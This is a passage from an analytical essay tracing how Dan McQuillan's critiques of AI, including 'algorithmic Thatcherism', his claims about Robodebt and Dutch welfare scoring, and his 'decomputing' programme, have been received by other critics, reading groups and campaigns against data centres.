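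Belshaw made more use of the idea. Early in 2025 he listened to a podcast in which the education writer Helen Beetham interviewed McQuillan, then looked through McQuillan's blog and found the 2023 post. He used it to explain why Labour's promise to "mainline" AI into the country's veins reminded him of the Conservatives. This comes close to a substantive use and shows one route by which the idea spread, though the example comes from a single personal blog.

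There is no sign that journalists, unions or scholars have adopted the phrase "algorithmic Thatcherism". Several writers have invoked Thatcher without using it. Doctorow accuses technology bosses of "vulgar Thatcherism" when they insist that their products could not work any other way. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives titled its October 2026 magazine *There is no alternative, again*, after Thatcher's best-known slogan. One contributor, Paris Marx, knew McQuillan's work, having interviewed him in March 2023 for the podcast episode *Why We Must Resist AI w/ Dan McQuillan*. But both uses are about inevitability, which is closer to AI Realism than to McQuillan's argument about privatisation, and either could have come from general knowledge of Thatcher rather than from his work.

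The same caution applies to overlapping arguments. Beetham, in *Chips with everything*, says the Tony Blair Institute's AI proposals are essentially its old plans for public service reform, and refers to her earlier piece "AI and the privatisation of everything". McQuillan writes of "the continued privatisation of everything". She may have taken the phrase from him, or both may have taken it from the past thirty years of left-wing writing. Rowlands covers American ownership, job losses and fraud detection in the benefits system, and the critics he favours are Kate Crawford, Ed Zitron and Doctorow. *Data-driven government*, an academic chapter, connects Thatcher with government by data through a different remark of hers, that there is no such thing as society.

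Part of the trouble may be that the slogan is so British. Mollema draws on McQuillan's account of how automation makes lives insecure, but observes that this insecurity is not exclusive to the United Kingdom.

### Australia and the Netherlands

In the most quoted passage of the Thatcherism post, McQuillan writes that "case after case, from Australia to the Netherlands" has proven that machine learning in welfare systems amplifies injustice. He does not name the cases there, but the notorious Australian case is Robodebt, a scheme that demanded money back from hundreds of thousands of benefit recipients between 2015 and 2019.

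Robodebt did enormous harm and involved no machine learning. The welfare department took a recipient's annual income from tax records, divided it by 26, and compared the result with what they had reported each fortnight. If the figures differed and the recipient could not produce old payslips, the department could treat the average as true and raise a debt.

This example uses invented figures. A woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, A$26,000 in total, and nothing for the other 13 fortnights of the year. While out of work, she correctly reports no income and receives a benefit of A$700 a fortnight. Suppose the rules let her earn A$200 a fortnight and then reduce her benefit by 50 cents for every further dollar. The department averages her income over the year and treats her as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight. On that income, her benefit should have been A$400 lower, so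 the department concludes that it overpaid her by A$400 in each of the 13 fortnights she was out of work. It claims a debt of A$5,200 that she does not owe.

Robodebt did not use machine learning. A clerk with a calculator could have made the same mistake, and automation only allowed the department to repeat it many times. The royal commission on Robodebt called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in July 2023, months before McQuillan's post, so the facts were available to him.

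The Dutch example is better. From 2013 the tax authority used a risk model to choose which applications for childcare benefit its staff should examine. *Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) describes the model as a self-learning algorithm that included Dutch citizenship status among its risk factors. Staff received the high-scoring files without any explanation of the score, much as McQuillan's theory predicts. But the penalties came from a harsh reading of the law, not from the model. Officials reclaimed a whole year's benefit over small errors, and the highest administrative court upheld that reading until 2019. Some of the worst investigations began with officials' own suspicions about a childcare agency.

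McQuillan could also have used the example of Rotterdam, where the city trained a machine learning model on past fraud investigations and used it to decide whose welfare payments to check. His *Predicted benefits, proven harms* links to the investigation by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports that exposed the system.

So the sentence is wrong about Australia and roughly right about the Netherlands. McQuillan could defend the Australian half by returning to the broad definition of AI in his book, which includes simpler scoring systems, and by pointing out that Robodebt treated an average as a fact about a particular fortnight. He had objected in June 2023 to applying statistics to individuals in this way. But he wrote "machine learning" in the post, and the error matters in practice because a ban on machine learning would not have stopped Robodebt. Although McQuillan expects little from lawsuits,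 it was a lawsuit that ended the scheme, when the government conceded in 2019 that a debt based on averaging was unlawful.

His political argument still holds after the correction and may even be stronger, because a government that presumes the poor are cheating can do terrible damage with simple arithmetic. Britain may soon provide a more direct test, since Rowlands reports that the Department for Work and Pensions plans to use machine learning to find fraud, recover overpayments and manage sanctions.

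### Among the other sceptics

The critics closest to McQuillan are the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna. In *The AI Con* (2025) they argue that "AI" is a marketing term, that chatbots extrude synthetic text without understanding it, and that the hype helps companies degrade work and public services. McQuillan also writes that ChatGPT "extrudes text", but his argument depends less than theirs on the claim that AI doesn't work. In *Resisting AI* he objects to ranking people by a single idea of what is best, and this objection would apply even to a perfectly accurate ranking.

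In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change a great deal because organisations adapt slowly. Like McQuillan, they doubt that superintelligence is a useful guide to policy, but they want society to become resilient to AI's failures while benefiting from the technology. McQuillan would probably call that AI Realism. Their position already differed from his in December 2022, when *ChatGPT is a bullshit generator* named three kinds of task for which chatbots would be useful: those where the user can easily check the answer, such as debugging; those where truth is irrelevant, such as fiction; and those where the training data contain a reliable source of truth, such as translation.

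Some critics on the left accept nearly all of McQuillan's charges but think refusal will fail. Cecile (2026), in *AI sucks. Hating it is not enough*, lists surveillance, exploited labour, lost skills and carbon emissions, but says that "we cannot uninvent it" or boycott it out of existence. She acknowledges that this sounds like the industry's own line. McQuillan could answer that technologies become inevitable when enough people believe they are, but Cecile treats refusal as a collective action problem, which belief does not solve. A design studio that gives up AI may lose its clients to one that doesn't. Refusal is more realistic for a welfare office, which has no competitors, and McQuillan's book is mostly about institutions of that kind.

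### What strong AI does to the argument

McQuillan's claim that models only guess has not held up. In 2023 he cited evidence that ChatGPT could multiply 24 by 18 but not 23 by 18, and concluded that its reasoning was a shallow effect of which sums appeared often in its training data. The historian Rutger Bregman reports in *An Inconvenient Truth About AI* that AI has since won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad and solved maths problems that had stumped researchers for decades. Nobody had found the answers to those older problems, so they could not have been a frequent pattern in the training data. Models do learn by predicting words, but this turns out to be a poor guide to what they can do once trained. Narayanan and Kapoor's version of the "bullshit" argument allowed for success at tasks whose results can be checked, and mathematical proof is a clear example. They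 also made mistakes, such as doubting that people would soon use chatbots in everyday life.

The claim that AI's benefits are speculative has not held up either. Bregman also cites a clinical trial in which an AI therapist halved patients' symptoms of depression in eight weeks. McQuillan can discount such results because he calls AI's product "fake knowledge, even when it seems to get it right". If a right answer counts as fake, no result could count against his argument. His later paper *Beyond AI* still describes AI as "unable to deliver on its promises".

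McQuillan's premises about ownership and welfare do not depend on how capable the models are. A few companies can control a good model as easily as a poor one, and a claimant who cannot see or contest a decision has the same grievance even if the software works well. Better models might lead to fewer false accusations, but they would not have stopped Dutch officials from reclaiming a year's benefit over a missing signature.

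The premise about jobs may be stronger if AI is capable. An employer who replaces people with shoddy software eventually notices and has to hire some of them back, but people replaced by good software lose their bargaining power for much longer. Pearson's *AI is coming for your job* builds a socialist argument on this basis. It takes the industry's predictions at face value and compares designers now with miners after 1979, citing a graphic designer whose income fell from £65,000 to £26,000. Pearson wants a high unconditional income and shorter hours without loss of pay. One designer's case is weak evidence about the wider labour market, and Rowlands calls the evidence on white-collar jobs "rather sketchy" even in 2026, but the argument is coherent without any claim that AI is stupid.

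Strong AI does weaken the case for refusing it outright. When its benefits were speculative, refusal seemed to harm nobody. But a health service that turned down an effective AI therapist would now leave some patients needlessly depressed, and anyone applying McQuillan's own ethics of care would have to take those patients into account.

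## Decomputing, reading groups and organising

Even reviewers who shared much of McQuillan's politics doubted his people's councils. Schneider calls the recent record of improvised, anti-institutional assemblies "tragically meager", especially against technology platforms and authoritarian states. He adds that co-operative platforms have floundered against venture-backed rivals, and that no notable assembly formed to resist ChatGPT. In his view, the closest thing to a major victory over corporate AI was the 2023 Writers Guild of America strike, which an old-fashioned union organised.

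In *Resisting AI ft. Dan McQuillan* (2022), a review for the technology newsletter Reboot, McKane Andrus and joice tang made a related complaint, that the book's paths forward were "vaguer than we had both hoped". They wanted to know what people who build AI should do besides resist it, and what an anti-fascist system might look like. Andrus, who had worked at the Partnership on AI, an organisation that promotes responsible AI, had often wanted a fuller theory of why AI harms people, and both thought the book supplied one.

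Schneider's objection is the more serious one because it concerns power. The writers could stop work, and the studios needed scripts. McQuillan's success stories also involve people who controlled something the other side needed or wanted. In *Labour's AI Action Plan* (2025), he describes 17-year-old students who walked out over an online learning platform from Facebook's non-profit arm and got rid of it. In Florence, workers at the GKN axle factory occupied the building when a hedge fund wanted to shut it, then raised money from the public to make cargo bikes and solar panels. Benefit claimants, the book's main concern, have nothing comparable to withhold.

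### A programme for less computing

Since 2024 McQuillan has been working on a fuller answer, which he calls decomputing. It means reducing society's dependence on large-scale computing while building tools that communities can control. The writer Ben Tarnoff had made a similar call in the *Guardian* in 2019, urging people to "decomputerize", partly for the sake of the climate.

McQuillan was using the word "decomputing" in his own sense by 11 June 2024, when he spoke at a workshop on the ecology of AI in Malmö. HOLO's *Dan McQuillan Considers the (Terrible) Ecology of AI* (2024) quotes him calling it "a logic for resisting datacentres". He gave it a wider meaning in the *Scottish Left Review* at about the same time. He also asked people there to put democratic decisions ahead of automation and to treat data as part of a commons instead of an asset.

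McQuillan would first reduce the number of new hyperscale data centres, the kind that Google, Microsoft and Amazon run. He says they typically cover at least 10,000 square feet and hold more than 5,000 servers. In a January 2025 article, he attacked the British government's plan for "AI Growth Zones", which would give developers land and power. He reports that existing data centres had already taken so much of West London's electricity supply that the Greater London Authority temporarily banned new housing there. When data centres compete with housing for electricity, residents have a reason to object to them, whatever they think of chatbots.

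Decomputing takes its economic aim from degrowth, the view that rich economies should deliberately use less energy and fewer materials, and put social needs first. McQuillan argues that AI companies depend on ever more data, computing and electricity, and that governments welcome them because they promise growth. A government that stopped treating growth as the goal would lose its main reason for making data centres easier to build.

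Deautomatisation means returning decisions from automated systems to people who know the situation. McQuillan's examples are teachers and students who oppose generative AI in the classroom, and healthcare workers and patients who challenge software that takes away time for human contact.

Communities would build convivial tools, of the kind Illich described, in place of large systems. McQuillan's *Resisting the Techno-Fascist Takeover* (2025) recommends judging these tools with Andrea Vetter's "Matrix of Convivial Technologies", a set of questions that includes how a technology affects relations between people and how it interacts with living organisms and ecologies.

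McQuillan still wants councils to ask these questions and make the decisions, but he now suggests that the councils could come from union branches, parent-teacher associations and activist groups. The book had treated councils and trade unions as more separate, as Andrus and tang noticed. The change partly meets Schneider's objection, since a union branch can call a strike, but a parent-teacher association mostly has to rely on persuasion.

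### What a council could do with it

Decomputing is specific enough to guide a campaign against a new data centre. The project has a site, a developer and usually an application that needs approval, so residents know what to oppose and when. McQuillan wants them to do this through their own assemblies "rather than by fruitlessly appealing to existing authorities". But existing authorities sometimes block these projects. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) cites a news report that the city council of Mississauga, Canada, voted to block data centre projects for a year. A people's assembly could have demanded this but would have had no legal power to order it.

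His pessimism is more justified in Britain, where ministers can override local planning objections to data centres. Even so, he tends to omit official channels when they work. His January 2025 article credits a grassroots campaign and a public inquiry with halting Robodebt, but doesn't mention the lawsuit.

A halt to new data centres would also not address the danger that McQuillan describes most vividly. His 2025 essay discusses how staff at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, set out to review all 76,000 contracts held by the Department of Veterans Affairs within 30 days. They had a tool ready by the second day. It was an ordinary language model with instructions to spare contracts that directly supported patient care and to mark diversity programmes as "munchable", or fit for cancellation.

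Stopping the next data centre would not have saved any contracts, because the model already existed. DOGE needed access to the records and the authority to cancel contracts. Deautomatisation is the relevant part of the programme, because the department's staff understood which services depended on which contracts. McQuillan observes that careful public servants made very little difference once outsiders controlled the payment systems, but he does not explain how a council of these public servants would have stopped them.

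Smaller decisions can involve trade-offs that McQuillan gives no rule for settling, and he gives no figure for how much computing is too much. For example, a hospital's union branch might apply Vetter's questions to software that listens to consultations and writes up the notes. The software lets the doctor look at the patient instead of the screen, which is good for relations between people, but it needs electricity and cooling water and makes the hospital dependent on the company that supplies it. Vetter's questions would help the branch to debate these benefits and drawbacks.

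He could more easily leave this open in January 2025, when he thought claims about AI agents already seemed "dated and discredited". That judgement has not held up, since agents are now in ordinary use. A council that refuses useful software loses its benefits, so it needs a way to decide when refusal is worth that loss.

McQuillan devotes much of his later papers to diagnosis. *AI Infrastructures, Total Mobilisation and Decomputing* (2025), a book chapter, borrows "total mobilisation" from the German writer Ernst Jünger to describe a state that lines up all its people and resources behind one mission, as McQuillan thinks Labour is doing with growth. *AI, Decomputing and the Interregnum* (2026), a preprint he revised in April, argues that the liberal push for digital sovereignty, in which countries run their own AI, plays into the hands of "emerging technofascism". This position rules out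 a compromise that many campaigners would find attractive. It follows from his premises, because a publicly owned data centre uses as much water as Google's, and a welfare office can misuse a British model as easily as an American one.

The September 2026 preprint, *Beyond AI*, is more constructive. McQuillan addresses it to people whose everyday infrastructure is already breaking down, and argues that they could reclaim essential services without waiting for the whole political and technical system to change. He draws on "largely forgotten British cybernetics" and on "destituent power", which means withdrawing from institutions instead of capturing or reforming them. He calls this "a plausibility argument", which seems accurate. It might persuade a community that it could run some of its own systems, but the community would still have to work out the staffing, funding and legal requirements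 itself.

### Who else uses the word

People other than McQuillan mostly use "decomputing" when introducing him. Alina Utrata, who hosts the podcast *The Anti-Dystopians*, interviewed him about it in 2025. In *Abolish AI!!*, her post about the episode, she wrote that she had come away "energized and excited" and ready to abolish AI. She had clearly taken up the argument. "Abolish" is also a much simpler demand than decomputing, and it is easier to use as a slogan.

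That July, Paris Marx interviewed McQuillan for a second time, in an episode presented in The Nation's *Decomputing for a Better Future* (2025). Marx has since published *Hyperscale*, a book about the kind of data centre that McQuillan wants to stop. The interview does not show that McQuillan influenced the book, because Marx was already a critic of the technology industry with his own podcast when the two first spoke in 2023. The Nation's description of *Hyperscale* stresses financial speculation and environmental costs, and does not use McQuillan's word "decomputing".

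McQuillan has also taken the idea to universities. In July 2025 he announced a talk called "Decomputing as Resistance" for a series at the University of Siegen in Germany. The following March he gave a webinar for Western University in Canada, *AI is a Morbid Symptom of the Interregnum* (2026). The title alludes to the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci, who wrote that morbid symptoms appear when an old order is dying and a new one cannot yet be born. These invitations show academic interest in McQuillan, but not that anyone in the audience went on to use the idea.

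*Beyond AI* appears to have had a modest readership. Its page on the research repository Zenodo recorded 2,295 views and 100 downloads within its first three months. Zenodo was warning visitors at the time about heavy traffic from bots and AI crawlers, so some of the views may not have come from people.

### Reading groups

There is far more evidence of people reading the 2022 book together. A neo-Luddite group at Iffy Books, a shop in Philadelphia, chose *Resisting AI* as its first text in the summer of 2023. The shop also issued McQuillan's ChatGPT essay as a pamphlet. The group met twice a month, and the organiser set about 30 pages for each meeting, with optional articles from other disciplines, and welcomed people who had not done the reading. The group was formed in response to ChatGPT, and its stated purpose was to organise better to protect the rights of workers and individuals. It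 therefore applied a book about welfare scores and policing to chatbots, only a few months after McQuillan had extended his own argument to them.

The book also attracted people who work in technology. In February 2025 Payberah (2025) reported that the Co-liberative Computing research group had opened its book club for the year with it. On 9 May, Careful Industries held a free one-hour online session for "hopeful technologists", who could put questions to McQuillan and then discuss the book. The previous session had covered *Imagination: A Manifesto* by the sociologist Ruha Benjamin. According to Careful Industries' *A reading group for hopeful technologists #3*, participants would be split into small groups if more than 12 came, which gives some idea of the scale. It invited people who wanted to "build and shape equitable alternatives". That aim fits the book's closing chapters better than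 its title, and is close to what Andrus and tang had hoped to find there.

The AI Skeptics Reading Group spent the longest on the book. Its organiser opened the series on 12 January 2026 with *AI Skeptics (Resisting AI, week 1)*, and the group read the introduction and seven chapters, one a week. Members received emails on Mondays and Thursdays, met by video on Thursday evenings and talked on the messaging app Signal in between. Each week had at least one companion text. The organiser paired the introduction with an article about refusing AI in libraries, and the chapter on necropolitics with "The TESCREAL bundle", a paper that connects the pursuit of AGI with eugenics. The companion to the chapter on AI violence was one of the organiser's old papers, according to the week 4 email.

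According to *Resisting AI week 8* (2026), the group moved its call on the last chapter to Sunday 8 March so that McQuillan could join at a reasonable hour. That day he posted the first version of *AI, Decomputing and the Interregnum* and shared the link in the group's chat. By Tuesday the organiser had added it to the next week's reading list. An idea can rarely be traced all the way from the book to a conversation and then to decomputing, and in this case the route depended on McQuillan being on the call.

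The pairing of texts makes influence harder to measure. A member who came away opposed to AI in libraries might have got the argument from the librarian rather than from McQuillan. The group had read *The AI Con* before McQuillan's book and went on to *Why We Fear AI* and *Disabling Intelligences*, so his was one of several critiques that members read within a few months.

33rd Ward Working Families, a political organisation in Chicago, also read the book. It has run its own candidates for public office since 2015 and elected one of its members, Rossana Rodríguez, as the ward's alderperson in 2019. Its book club split *Resisting AI* between July and August, according to the club's page, *book club resisting ai*. The year was almost certainly 2026, because the organisation made the page with Solidarity Tech, software it adopted in late 2025.

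That change of software was a small act of resistance to the technology industry, but McQuillan did not prompt it. In *software for the many reclaiming our data from billionaires*, a member explains that the group left its previous supplier, NationBuilder, partly because the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had backed it and partly because it was clunky and expensive. The member defines "technofascism" and urges other groups to check who owns their tools, but does not cite McQuillan. The group had acted on these concerns more than six months before it started reading his book, which it probably chose because members already agreed with much of it.

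### Workers and data centres

*Resisting AI Solutionism through Workplace Collective Action* (Zheng, Huber, Stark and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar effort at the University of Michigan, where a coalition of librarians, faculty, other staff and students had been organising against AI since autumn 2024 in response to austerity and the threat that AI would replace workers. The coalition held a public workshop to question whether the university had to use AI at all, and then worked with other campus organisations to keep a space open for organising.

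A coalition that crosses departments and ranks and questions whether the institution needs the technology is close to what McQuillan means by a council. The AI Skeptics organiser noticed the resemblance and paired the paper with the chapter on people's councils, as *Resisting AI, week 7* (2026) shows. By then the coalition had existed for more than a year. The pairing is good evidence that a reader found the chapter useful for understanding a local example, but it does not show where the coalition got its ideas.

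The book's closest link to a live campaign is through the reading group. The campaign opposed a data centre that the University of Michigan planned with Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. The university called it a "high-performance computing facility". According to *The AI Con Chapter 5* (2025), opponents in nearby Ypsilanti were already in the news by 10 November 2025, when the group was still reading Bender and Hanna's book. In December, the group read a petition and letters from the campaign, listed in *Intersession Readings* (2025), and it began *Resisting AI* a month later.

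The campaign began before the group read the book, so the reading cannot have caused it, though it could still have helped people explain what they were doing. On 2 March the organiser hoped that future guests would help members connect the fight over the data centre with other struggles, and McQuillan's broad account of AI as technology, institutions and ideology suits that aim. But in the emails, the organiser does not attribute any of the campaign's tactics to McQuillan.

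The most detailed tactic in the emails was electoral, although McQuillan tells people not to waste their time appealing to existing authorities. Two days after the call with him, the organiser sent out *Why We Fear AI, introduction* (2026), which asked readers in Michigan to join the Democratic Party by 19 March. They could then vote at its convention on 19 April to replace Jordan Acker, a university regent whom the organiser accused of rubber-stamping the data centre, with Amir Makled, a lawyer who opposed it. The email offered help with transport, accommodation and childcare, and explained why votes from outside south-east Michigan might count for more. Trying to elect a new regent made sense because the regents had a say over the project.

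Protests against data centres have spread well beyond the places where people were reading McQuillan. The organiser reported in a December email that residents of Chandler, Arizona, appeared to have defeated a proposal, and *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* cites a July 2026 report of activists throwing acid at a Microsoft data centre project in Amsterdam. McQuillan lists several reasons why neighbours might object, including power cuts, water use and the constant hum of cooling systems, and none of them requires a theory of fascism or degrowth. An assembly that put Vetter's questions to a developer, or a union that wrote decomputing into its demands, would be much better evidence than these protests that his programme had reached the people it was meant for.
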